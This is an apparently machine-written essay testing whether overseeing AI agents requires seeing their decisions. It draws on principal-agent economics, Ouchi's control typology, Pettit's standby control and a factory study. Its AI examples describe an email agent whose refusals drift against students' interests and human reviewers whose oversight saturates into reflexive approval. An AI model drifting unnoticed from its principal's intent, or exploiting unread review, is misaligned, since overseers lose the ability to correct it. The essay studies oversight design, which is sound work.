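# Whether oversight requires seeing decisions or only setting intent and constraints

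## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

To delegate is to let someone else decide on one's behalf. Armies, legislatures, company boards and managers do this constantly, and they never see most of the resulting decisions. They set goals and limits in advance, review the results, and step in when they learn of problems. An old question in economics, law and military doctrine is whether this counts as oversight, or whether those in charge must also see what their delegates decide. The question now also concerns anyone who hands work to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a long series of actions without asking permission at each step.

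*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research group leader who hands her correspondence to an AI agent. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining low-priority requests and passing on to her whatever needs her attention. Over one week it declines a number of meetings, each for a decent reason: she was already booked, she did not know the person, or the topic was peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, when she has already committed the time to journalists and collaborators, so the refusals fall disproportionately on students. Supervising students matters a great deal to her, but she never wrote that down, and no single refusal would have alerted her to the pattern.

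In economics, she is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone else decides, and the program is her agent. People and offices can be agents too, but "AI agent" always means a program. Her intent is the purpose and desired end state from which the agent works out what to do. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do, fixed before it acts, such as a ban on sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group. An outcome measure is a number that stands for results without showing how the agent reached them, such as the share of the week's messages that got an answer within a day. Escalation is when the agent hands a message up to her because of a rule or its own judgement. Oversight is her practice of learning how the agent uses its delegated power and correcting that use.

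### What a principal can see, and when

The group leader might look at four things. Her instructions show what she asked for. A single decision, such as the refusal sent to one student on Tuesday, shows how the agent interpreted those instructions in one case. A pattern across decisions, such as a count of refusals by kind of correspondent, can show what no single refusal does. The fourth is results, such as an empty inbox, a calendar without clashes, and in time perhaps a student who has fallen behind.

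She could learn the pattern from a table without opening any messages, so seeing decisions need not mean reading them one by one. But someone has to think of counting students separately, and she is unlikely to ask for that count before she notices that she is worried about students. In Baum and colleagues' account, inspecting what the agent did afterwards would let her discover expectations she already held but had never put into words.

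Learning only the outcome of a decision does not count as seeing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes the same distinction between outcome-level monitoring, which checks the final result, and process-level monitoring, which follows the intermediate steps and methods. Process-level monitoring takes more resources, but the paper calls it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result.

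She can look before the agent acts, while it acts or afterwards. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar division between design time, run time and inspection time. Before the agent starts, she can test it on invented messages. Once it is running, she can approve each reply before it goes out, which lets her see real decisions while she can still stop them. She can also watch it work and interrupt it, or read the logs on Friday. The timing matters more for acts she cannot undo, such as sending out a confidential manuscript, than for those she can, such as booking a meeting.

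In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running, partly because agents can do costly or irreversible things. Baum and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of delegating. If the group leader reviewed every action properly, she would be back to making individual decisions all day.

### Oversight and control

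*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight, two terms that writers on AI often treat as one. In the paper's account, control operates before or during the act and at the level of operations, for example through a permission that the agent lacks or a person who can halt it. Oversight either comes after the act or belongs to policy and governance, and much of it consists of finding failures, repairing them and changing incentives. The paper draws on older work about company boards, which defined control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching others' activities without doing things directly. Overseers still need some form of control to prevent a failure, and they can do nothing if they cannot detect failures.

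*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a process and intervene when necessary, without taking part in every decision. By this definition, a clerk who rubber-stamps each of a program's outputs is not overseeing its decisions, even though the clerk takes part in all of them.

The definition of oversight can settle the question before it is argued. Baum and colleagues use "anticipatory oversight" largely to mean writing down purposes, limits, relevant considerations and conditions for escalation before the agent begins. Manheim and Homewood would class most of that as control. Counting written instructions as oversight partly answers the question in favour of setting only intent and constraints. The definition above, on which oversight involves learning how the agent uses its power, leans the other way because it requires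 the principal to learn something, but it leaves open whether results and the occasional escalated case are enough.

### The two positions

On one view, setting intent and constraints is enough, provided that the principal picks a capable agent and judges it by results. Baum and colleagues trace the standard version to the management writer Peter Drucker, whose manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work and assesses performance afterwards. There are good reasons for this view. A principal has limited attention, and saving it is much of the reason to delegate. The agent also usually knows more about the case at hand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that even where effective oversight of AI agents is possible, setting it up can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that made them worth deploying.

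On 30 April 1864, before the spring campaign, Abraham Lincoln wrote to General Grant, in a letter that the website Mr. Lincoln's White House reproduces: "The particulars of your plans I neither know, or seek to know." But in March 1863 his Secretary of War, Edwin Stanton, had sent Charles Dana to Grant's army with orders "to report to me every day what you see", as Emerging Civil War's *Charles A. Dana* (2024) recounts. Dana was still reporting in June 1864, some six weeks after Lincoln's letter. He told Stanton whose troops would cross the James River next, that the pontoons were late, and that the cavalry had lost 50 men on the 13th, according to *No. 2. Dispatches of Charles A. Dana, Assistant Secretary of War*. The episode therefore supports a weaker claim than Lincoln's sentence does on its own. Lincoln did not ask for Grant's plans in advance, but his War Department had its own observer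 of what Grant did with his freedom.

The opposing view is that a principal who doesn't see actual decisions has control in name only, especially once the agents far outnumber and outpace those they answer to. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, that people who review only outputs miss errors, and that AI agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when there is more output than reviewers can handle. They come to trust the output, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it, while the principal still has formal authority, the paperwork and the ability to stop the agents.

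Baum and colleagues combine parts of both views. They want most of the overseer's effort to go into what happens before the act, which sounds like the first view, but they also call inspection the "engine" of the whole process and treat skipping it as a failure by the principal. They admit that documented instructions and scheduled inspections can satisfy a regulator without changing anything. Fewer people defend the strictest form of the first view, that nobody ever needs to look at the decisions, than one would expect from its slogans.

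### The argument in five premises

The argument to be tested is that a principal who cannot see agents' decisions ends up controlling them in name only. "Drift" is a gap that opens between what agents do and what the principal would want, whether or not anyone intends it. An audit is a direct inspection of decisions the principal has selected, and an alarm is a signal that reaches the principal only when something has gone wrong.

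1. Stated intent and constraints leave cases open.
2. A principal can correct drift from unstated intent only by learning of decisions that show it.
3. Outcome measures do not show such drift reliably.
4. Audits, alarms and agents' own reports do not keep pace as agents multiply and speed up.
5. A right to correct that the principal cannot use is nominal.

The conclusion is that a principal who sets intent and constraints without seeing decisions has only nominal control over whatever the intent left unsaid, and that more and faster agents make this worse. It does not extend to constraints that are technically enforced. If the group leader's program cannot attach files, for example, her ban on sending manuscripts as attachments works whether she looks or not. The argument also does not require her to see *every* decision. She could audit a few, if that were enough to give her real control.

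Contract theory supports premise 1. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that parties cannot specify every contingency in advance, so a great deal depends on who has the right to decide the remaining cases. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the group leader's agent may decline unsolicited media requests, but then one comes from a long-standing collaborator writing as a journalist. They doubt that a more detailed rule would have anticipated this case. The premise does not apply to everything, however. Manheim and Homewood note that the pumps that inject fuel into an engine work too fast for human supervision and do not need it, because engineers can describe the whole system and every relevant scenario beforehand. The number and importance of the cases left open vary with the task.

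The word "only" in premise 2 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If two students complain or leave the group, the leader has evidence of drift without having seen a single refusal, and she can change her instructions. Premise 2 therefore needs premise 3, that such results arrive too late, too rarely or too ambiguously to rely on. Premise 2 may also fail because an agent who shares the principal's values may notice the problem and fix it unasked, leaving her nothing to correct. Baum and colleagues think this works much better with people than with programs. Human subordinates absorb unstated purposes through training and working life, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters; neither is reliably possible with an AI agent. If Baum and colleagues are right, premise 2 could hold for programs but fail for a well-trained human staff.

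Premise 4 is a claim about relative speed, and it includes agents' reports because long chains of delegation depend on them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which A delegates to B, and B passes part of the task to C. A often cannot monitor C at all and instead receives B's signed summary of C's work, so A can at best judge how well B monitors. Methods of review can also improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, together with batch review and AI-assisted review. Whether such methods keep up is an empirical question.

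Premise 5 is nearly a definition, and it echoes economists' distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. The word "cannot" needs care. A principal who seldom overrules anyone may still influence agents who expect that she might, so rare use of a right is weak evidence that the right has no effect.

### How much one person can read

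In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives V × L ≤ C as a condition for genuine review, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When VL exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(VL) falls below one, and reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. Naito holds that if this persists, review becomes nominal. He calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he developed it for fields such as patent examination, where anyone may submit work and reviewers are accountable for errors.

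A person who can read 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She can review all the work of ten agents that each make 20 decisions a day. If she oversees 10,000 agents that each make 500, they produce five million decisions a day, and she can read only one in 25,000, because there are a thousand times as many agents and each makes 25 times as many decisions. Even if she never reads two decisions by the same agent, 9,800 agents go unexamined on any given day, and she needs 50 days to read one decision from every agent.

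The 0.004% figure does not by itself show whether such low coverage matters. A random sample of 200 can reveal a common fault in five million decisions about as well as in five thousand, though it would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs in only a few hundred of the five million. Full coverage does not guarantee effective oversight either. Where no better metric exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough one that multiplies the share of the work that the overseer covers, the share of failures in that work that she detects, and the share of detected failures that she remedies. By this metric, someone who reads everything, notices one error in ten and can undo half of those she notices corrects 5% of the errors. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, so the person with ten agents may be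 doing worse than her 100% coverage implies.

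## Formal authority, real authority and limits set in advance

A principal who can read only one decision in 25,000 may still influence the others. The limits she set beforehand apply to all of them, provided something enforces those limits, and she keeps the right to overrule any decision she happens to see. According to Premise 5, this right is nominal if she cannot use it. Economists have modelled what limits achieve when the principal observes nothing, and what happens to a right to decide when its holder knows too little to use it.

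### A cap that works unseen

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the delegation problem in 1977. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who is better informed but wants something a little different. She cannot pay or fine him according to what he chooses, so she can only fix in advance the set of actions open to him. Ball and Gao (2023) describe her trade-off in *Benefiting from Bias*. The agent can use what he knows only if he has discretion, but he will also use that discretion to move the decision towards what he wants.

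Suppose a director lets a division manager set his own budget. The right budget depends on circumstances that only the manager knows, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of pounds). The director wants the right budget, and the manager always wants b more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the budget chosen and the one they want. Holmström proved that in this case, which economists use as their standard example, the best rule lets the manager choose freely within an interval. Because this manager always wants too much, the rule amounts to a cap.

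Moving the cap changes only the budgets that would otherwise exceed it, so the director should set it at the average right budget across those cases. Suppose the cap starts to bind when the right budget is s. The manager then wants s + b, so the cap must equal s + b. The cap binds for right budgets between s and 1, which average (1 + s)/2. Setting s + b equal to (1 + s)/2 gives s = 1 − 2b and a cap of 1 − b.

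With b = 0.2, the cap is £800,000, and it binds whenever the right budget is above £600,000, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the manager overspends by 0.2, for a loss of 0.04. When the cap binds, the error ranges from 0.2 too much to 0.2 too little, and the average loss is about 0.013. The expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. For any b up to one half, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3.

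| Rule | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager chooses freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Cap at 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Fixed budget of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.2, the cap removes about a quarter of the loss from full discretion without the director looking at any budgets. This counts against any version of the argument that treats unseen decisions as uncontrolled. But a director who knew the circumstances herself would have no loss, so the remaining 0.029 is due to her ignorance. And in the 60% of cases where the cap does not bind, the manager spends exactly what he would have spent without it. This is roughly what one would expect from the conclusion of the five-premise argument.

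In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set of permitted actions for a much wider range of preferences than in this simple case. They found that an interval is still best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, but not always. Ball and Gao cite an earlier result for agents whose bias changes sharply with circumstances, where the principal does better to permit just two actions and nothing in between.

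### What the director has to know already

The calculation assumes that the director knows a good deal, including the size of the manager's bias. If she believes that b is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, her cap of £800,000 is too generous and her expected loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if she had fixed the budget at £500,000 and ignored the manager. If he instead wants to spend 0.2 too little, the cap never binds and her expected loss is again 0.04. A floor of £200,000 would guard against underspending without increasing her loss if he turned out to be an overspender, but she would set one only if she had considered that he might underspend.

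The principal also has to know her own aim. In the model, she knows she wants the budget to match circumstances, and she and the agent disagree only about the amount. The research group leader could easily have limited refusals to students, but she did not know that she needed to. Delegation theory can help a principal decide where to limit a quantity she has already identified, but it offers little help in identifying which quantities need limits.

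The limit must also be enforceable without examining the manager's decisions. A bank can refuse a payment above £800,000 without asking what it is for. If the director's limit were "no unreasonable risks", somebody would have to examine the manager's decisions to tell whether he had kept to it.

The last assumption is that the director can commit herself to leaving permitted choices alone. The cap achieves its 0.029 only if she can, and seeing decisions can be a disadvantage because it tempts her to intervene. Suppose she sees that the manager has chosen £500,000. She knows his bias is £200,000, so she can work out that the right budget was £300,000, and she will want to cut his figure. A manager who expects cuts will pad his figure, and then she can no longer work out the right budget from it. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who has no formal way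 to commit but deals with a long succession of agents, so her conduct towards one can affect what the next will tell her. The best arrangements in that setting still resemble familiar ones, including centralised decisions and thresholds below which the agent is free. Thresholds do well when the bias is small.

All this assumes that the manager already knows more than the director. Ball and Gao study the case where he must first spend effort to find out the right budget. Without investigating, a manager with a small bias of 0.1 would ask for 0.6, the average right budget plus his bias. If the director bans budgets close to 0.6, an ignorant manager has to pick one he expects to be too high or too low, which gives him a reason to investigate. Ball and Gao prove that when the bias is small enough, the best rule combines a cap with a gap of this kind. They also show that, for a range of effort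 levels required to investigate, the director prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one, because the gap then penalizes his ignorance while harming her less. A limit can therefore affect how much the manager learns as well as how he uses what he knows.

### Who decides when the principal does not know

Premise 5 concerns the director's other instrument, her right to overrule. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model how someone can hold this kind of formal authority without having real authority. They mention shareholders who have little control over the board, a board that the top executives may dominate, and executives who often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

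In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. At least one would be disastrous for each of them, so neither wants to choose blindly. The principal's favourite project earns her a profit B, and the agent's favourite gives him a private benefit G, such as an easier job or better career prospects. The principal can expect a fraction α of B from the agent's favourite, and he can expect a fraction β of G from hers. These fractions measure how far the two agree. Each then investigates, which is a greater burden the more effort they make. The principal has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e.

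If the principal has formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

- principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, less the cost of her effort;
- agent: E·β·G + (1 − E)·e·G, less the cost of his effort.

The principal is informed with probability E, and then picks her own favourite whatever the agent recommends. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, which he is with probability e, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, which is his real authority. If E is 0.9 and e is 0.5, he decides 5% of the time. If E falls to 0.1 and his effort, and therefore e, stays the same, he decides 45% of the time, although the principal's right to overrule him is unchanged.

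A principal who can't tell the projects apart does best to approve the agent's proposal unread. The proposal is worth αB to her on average, whereas refusing it would get her nothing, and if she picked a project at random she might choose the disastrous one. Under some legal arrangements, a proposal takes effect without approval unless the principal objects in time, as in the dispute over the US Federal Communications Commission's universal service fund.

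This strongly supports premise 5, with one exception that Aghion and Tirole point out. The principal's authority becomes completely ineffective only because, in the basic model, any project the agent would propose is at least as good for her as no project. Suppose instead that one of the projects he might propose would lose her money, and he can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to sign anything until he shows her that he isn't proposing that project. She still has no information of her own, but her power to refuse has made him disclose some of his. A right to refuse can therefore be useful to an ignorant principal if she can put the burden of proof on the agent and easily check the proof.

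### Overload, and why it can pay

When the principal has m subordinates instead of one, each project she looks into makes it harder to look into another. As m grows, she investigates each project less, E falls, and real authority passes to the subordinates. Urgency has a similar effect. In a variant where the principal can start investigating only after receiving a proposal, and each day of delay costs her a day's profit, she investigates short-lived products less thoroughly. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal at once without investigating.

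Aghion and Tirole found that this need not hurt the director, because the manager's effort depends on hers. A manager who expects to be overruled has little reason to find out which projects are good, so he works harder when she stops interfering. Suppose, for illustration, that his probability of being informed is e = 0.9(1 − E), where E is hers, and that the two of them largely agree, with α = 0.9. If she is informed half the time, he is informed 45% of the time and she expects a profit of about 0.70B. If overload cuts her probability to 0.1, his rises to 0.81 and she expects about 0.76B, before counting the effort she saves, even though his real authority has risen from about 23% to 73%.

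Aghion and Tirole also show that in their model a firm of the best size is always overloaded, in the sense that one more subordinate would reduce profit if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. The extra subordinate is worth having because people believe that a boss with too much to read will not meddle with the others. She might prefer to avoid the overload by promising to work less, but nobody would believe the promise.

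The director gains from giving less attention only if the agent's preferences match hers closely enough. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same fall in attention cuts her expected profit from 0.61B to 0.46B. The model assumes she knows α, but a real principal has to estimate it. If she approves everything unread, she gets little of the evidence that would show α had fallen, and the more she trusts the agent, the less reason she has to investigate.

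The gain also requires an agent who tries harder when left alone. If the agent's effort e does not respond to the principal's effort E, the effect disappears and overload only costs the principal money. This may be true of a program whose effort does not depend on how often its user overrules it. The result also does not cover misconduct that both sides can recognise beforehand, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models of such cases, in which closer checking makes the agent behave better and there is no initiative to discourage.

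Their model separates two claims that critics of unseen delegation tend to conflate: that a principal who does not look loses control of the decision, and that this leaves her worse off. The model supports the first, but the second depends on α and on the agent's response. Someone who defends setting only intent and constraints could accept premise 5 and reply that the control was not worth having.

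Real authority is hard to measure in practice. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since a subordinate who knows his favourite project will be rejected may never propose it.

### Standing by

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a form of control in which a principal may seldom need to act. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), he asks how a state could hold power over its citizens without dominating them, that is, without subjecting them to a will they do not control. He thinks citizens need to share equally in imposing constraints on how the state uses its power, but they need not consent to each law, or agree on a common will and command the state to carry it out.

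His model for this is a private arrangement. You travel abroad too often on impulse, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. One Friday you ask to have it that day, and he refuses. He has interfered with you, but on terms you set, so he has not dominated you. This is a clear case of control through a limit fixed in advance, but it does not show that such control works unseen, because you are there every time he uses the power you meant to give him. If he lent the passport to somebody else during the months when you did not ask for it, your terms would not help you, and you might never find out.

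Control need not involve constant action. In a keynote handout, Pettit (2024) distinguishes hands-on from arm's-length control, and active from standby control. A herdsman has standby control when he rides along with the cattle, lets them go where they like, and acts only when some stray. Even if he does nothing all day, he controls where the herd goes, because he would have turned it back if it had gone the wrong way.

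This is a serious rival to Aghion and Tirole's account, because the idle herdsman would have almost no control if control were measured by how often the principal determines what happens. But their framework can accommodate him. It includes contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards at some cost. She intervenes only when she discovers that letting him continue would cause a large loss. Aghion and Tirole also describe a boss who builds a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she could have intervened in smaller matters and chose not to.

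Standby control requires less sight than approving every move, but the principal must be able to see reliably whatever would make him intervene. A herdsman must know where the permitted ground ends and notice an animal crossing the edge soon enough to ride over and turn it back, but he doesn't need to follow its every step or know which grass it ate. In thick fog he would have the same right to intervene and the same horse, but he could control only the few animals around him. Clear weather does not help much either if the danger is a poisonous plant in the middle of the pasture.

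Citizens, similarly, can stand ready to protest only against abuses they can detect, so this kind of control depends on freedom of information and a press that can use it. By Pettit's test, control is effective enough if a citizen who suffers from an unwelcome decision, such as a zoning change that lowers the value of her house, can regard it as tough luck and has no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will. But a single zoning decision looks much the same whether it is bad luck or malice, so she may need to know how the planners treated other streets to tell which it was. Pettit also holds that someone can be under another's power without being aware of it, so the absence of resentment is not enough to pass the test.

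### Full access or a reliable alarm

A director could receive a copy of every decision her managers make and read none of them. Another could receive no copies but have an alarm that sounds whenever a manager does something she would want to stop, early enough for her to stop it.

The first director has perfect access but, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, an E of zero, so her managers decide everything. Her archive still lets her find out what happened when somebody complains, and some managers will behave as though she were reading it as long as they think she might be. They will stop once they realise that she never does. The second director has less information by any ordinary measure but far more control, because she can correct exactly the decisions that need correcting, as the herdsman does. If seeing decisions means having the records available, it is not sufficient for control, and a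 good enough alarm makes it unnecessary.

The second director's advantage comes mostly from having a reliable alarm. To be reliable, the alarm must distinguish the decisions she would want to stop from the rest. That requires access to the decisions, or to effects that follow them closely, and a standard that matches her aims, including those she has never written down. She has delegated the work of looking to someone or something else. The research group leader would have needed an equally reliable alarm, and it is hard to see how she could have specified one.

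A more ordinary alarm would sound only for large departures. In the budget example with b = 0.2, a manager with full discretion overspends by £200,000 every time. If the director sets her alarm to sound at errors of £250,000, it will never go off, and she will bear the whole expected loss of 0.04. Adding the cap lowers the loss to 0.029, but the alarm stays silent because no error exceeds £200,000 in either direction. It would also stay silent if the manager were perfectly loyal or if the alarm were broken. To tell these cases apart, the director would have to examine how the manager arrived at some of the budgets.

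## Controlling behaviour, controlling results and relying on shared values

Examining how the manager arrived at a budget helps the director only if she can tell a sound method from a poor one. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi made this one of two conditions that determine how an organisation can control its workers. He reasoned that a principal can monitor only people's actions and the results. Monitoring actions is useful if she knows which ones produce the result she wants, and monitoring results is useful if she can measure them with reasonable precision. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases.

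| | She knows which actions produce the result | She does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **She can measure results well** | Watch behaviour or measure results (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure results (a women's fashion boutique) |
| **She cannot** | Watch behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Neither works (a research laboratory) |

In the can plant, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Cans are easy to inspect, so they are an odd example of results that are hard to measure, but the reasoning holds. Nobody can write rules for being a good fashion buyer, so the boutique judges its buyers by sales, profit margins, stock turnover and how much it has to mark down their unsold dresses.

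Apollo had a perfect outcome measure, which was whether the capsule got to the moon and back. Ouchi notes that hundreds of ground controllers still monitored every step, because a single failure would have been too serious to accept. This gives premise 3 some support that does not depend on outcome measures being bad, since even an exact measure can't be used for correction if it arrives after the loss.

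A research laboratory cannot rely on controlling behaviour, because nobody knows which behaviour leads to a breakthrough, or on controlling results, because it may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to learn what an obscure discovery was worth. A research director could read every notebook and still not know whom to correct, so seeing decisions does not by itself give her control. She can still choose whom to hire and influence what they care about. Ouchi calls this clan control, and describes laboratories that recruit a select few whose schooling has taught them the right values, then reinforce those values through rituals such as hard questioning in seminars, professional meetings and journal articles.

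Ouchi rules out the alternatives a little too quickly. The director may not recognise a future breakthrough, but she can recognise fabricated data, so checking notebooks still has some use. She also needs some reason to think that the values she selects for lead to discoveries, which is itself a belief about what produces results.

### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

Ouchi had spent two years working with the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses, which only stored the items and sent them out, employed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers. The purchasers asked three or four manufacturers for a price and relied mostly on competition to keep them in check, so they didn't have to find out how efficiently a supplier made a part. Picking an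 order off the warehouse shelves had no market price, so foremen watched the workers, held them to written rules and checked each person's output at the end of the day.

In Ouchi's terms, purchasing relied mainly on a market and warehousing on a bureaucracy. A market needs prices and a shared expectation that everyone will punish a cheat. A bureaucracy needs rules, and workers who accept that superiors may direct and inspect them. Its rules leave some cases open, as premise 1 implies, and Ouchi suggests writing rules for 90% of events and letting superiors settle the other 10%. A clan has neither prices nor explicit rules, so its members have to agree on much more, including a broad range of values and beliefs.

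These forms do not match the table exactly. Markets and bureaucracies both depend on measurement, and the boutique counts as a bureaucracy because a superior reads the buyers' figures and orders corrections. In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980), Ouchi restated the choice in terms of how far people's goals diverge and how hard it is to assess their performance. Markets are efficient when goals diverge but performance is easy to assess, and clans are efficient when performance is hard to assess but people share goals. Bureaucracies suit a moderately high degree of both problems. He offers no efficient form for cases where goals diverge widely and nobody can assess the work, the situation that most worries critics of unseen delegation. In his 1979 paper, Ouchi warned that measuring ambiguous work tends to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour, a description that fits the sales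 targets at the bank Wells Fargo decades later.

### Whether measuring results replaces watching

Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring outputs are independent of each other, not substitutes. Managers watch behaviour when they understand how the work produces its results and can therefore give useful instructions. They use output measures when they need to provide legitimate evidence of performance.

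That second cause is a reason to be cautious about outcome measures. A division may report a figure because its manager needed something to show his superiors, whether or not it measures what they care about. But the finding is about when managers use each method, and it doesn't show how well either works. A director with excellent outcome measures might be able to watch less without losing anything, even if few directors do.

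### Why an agent may conform when someone is watching

In the budget example, the danger was that the director would meddle. Seeing decisions can also make them worse even if she never interferes. The economist Andrea Prat found this in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), using a model of an agent who cares only about seeming able.

Suppose a fund manager has to decide whether to buy shares in a company that has an even chance of taking off. There is also an even chance that he is skilled, but neither he nor his investor knows whether he is. A skilled manager's research always identifies a company that will take off, but is right only half the time about one that won't. An unskilled manager's research is right half the time about either kind. The manager's decision is right if he buys a company that takes off or declines one that doesn't. The probabilities come from Prat's example, and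 the fund is an illustration.

If the investor learns only whether he was right, he does best to follow his research, which is right five times in eight. A success raises her estimate of the chance that he is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it. Now suppose she also sees what he did. If she expects him to follow his research, she will estimate the chance that he is skilled as follows:

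| | Company takes off | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| He bought | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He declined | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never makes the manager look worse than declining, and it makes him look much better if the company does very well, because a skilled manager would have bought it. So he buys even when his research is unfavourable. He is then right only half the time, and the investor learns nothing about his skill, because skilled and unskilled managers now act alike.

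This happens only when one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other. Suppose skilled managers could also identify at least three quarters of the companies that won't take off. A manager whose research was negative would then have enough to lose by buying that he could follow his research even with the investor watching. She should watch in that case, since she would learn more about him without making his decisions worse. Prat also points out that an investor who would do better not to look has to commit to not looking in advance, because once the manager has decided, she will always want to know what he did.

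Prat cites American data in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds and asked their managers to explain their strategies. The comparison is consistent with his model, but it does not isolate the effect of monitoring.

The model assumes that the investor always finds out whether the manager was right, and that the manager's only aim is to look skilled. These assumptions leave little room for the kind of drift described in premise 2. Prat relaxes the first assumption by letting the investor observe results only some of the time. The more reliably she observes results, the more often she can also observe actions without making the manager conform, because only the fear of being seen to fail deters him from conforming. An investor who observes results unreliably therefore cannot simply make up for it by watching actions more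 closely.

Prat takes this as a reason not to reveal decisions before their consequences are known. He notes that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the authorities have implemented it. But waiting may not be enough, because the investor in the example sees the result as well as the decision, and the manager still buys contrary to what his own research suggests.

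### Curtains in a phone factory

Prat's fund manager makes a different decision because someone will see it. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes factory workers in southern China who changed how they worked while someone was watching, then changed back. Their 14,000-person plant belonged to one of the world's largest contract manufacturers. Managers could see across whole factory floors, hat colours showed everyone's role, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output.

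Ethan Bernstein placed three students, all born in China, on the production lines as ordinary workers for a month. Their colleagues taught them faster ways of doing the job and to return to the official way whenever a manager came into sight. One student estimated that a shortcut for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the approved method. Extra workers, whom the rules did not allow, left the line during visits. On one line, the person filling in the whiteboard wrote down 240 units for the hour without checking the computer. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to go faster. They told the students that explaining a better method to management took more effort than hiding it.

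Bernstein then ran an experiment on 16 lines, each with a day shift and a night shift. He chose two at random, and the factory surrounded them with curtains for five months. The curtains were a worker's idea. Average output on the curtained lines rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the others stayed at 218 or 219. Bernstein puts the gain at as much as 10–15%. His regressions, which adjust in various ways for differences between lines and days, give roughly 15 to 25 extra units an hour, or 7% to 12% of the earlier rate.

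Output also rose on the night shift, which thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. This suggests the gain was not just the extra effort people sometimes make when they know they are in a study. The workers attributed it about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out ideas before having to defend them, and spending less time on interruptions and hiding.

Even with the curtains up, managers and customers could follow defect-free output on computers in real time, and managers could walk in. Workers on the same line could now see more of what their colleagues were actually doing. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and many people went inside to find out what had changed. In Ouchi's terms, managers had been running the lines like the can plant, with an official step for everything, although the workers knew more about which steps worked.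 Good output figures meant managers could run the lines more like the boutique.

Bernstein acknowledges that he studied a single site, that he tested privacy for groups rather than individuals, and that he never had the chance to remove the curtains and see whether output fell. The sample of two curtained lines was also small. The shortcuts were harmless only to the extent that the defect count captured everything that mattered. For example, some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to work faster. If that had caused faults that appeared only after a year of use, the hourly figures would still have improved.

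The managers had an open view of the floor but did not see the workers' real decisions, because the workers deliberately worked differently when watched. The students did see those decisions, because they worked alongside people who did not know the students were researchers. The factory is therefore better evidence against conspicuous watching than against learning what agents do. Prat's and Bernstein's findings both come from settings where the principal had good information about results, so neither is a reason to stop observing decisions where that information is poor.

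### Judging people before they decide

Clan control is meant for situations where results are hard to measure and watching people work does not help much. It is expensive to set up. Ouchi describes a choice between paying to find people who already fit and paying for a system to instruct, monitor and correct people who don't. Careful selection requires a wide search and higher wages, but it reduces the need for supervision later. Close monitoring can work with almost anyone, but it tends to alienate people, who then need even more supervision.

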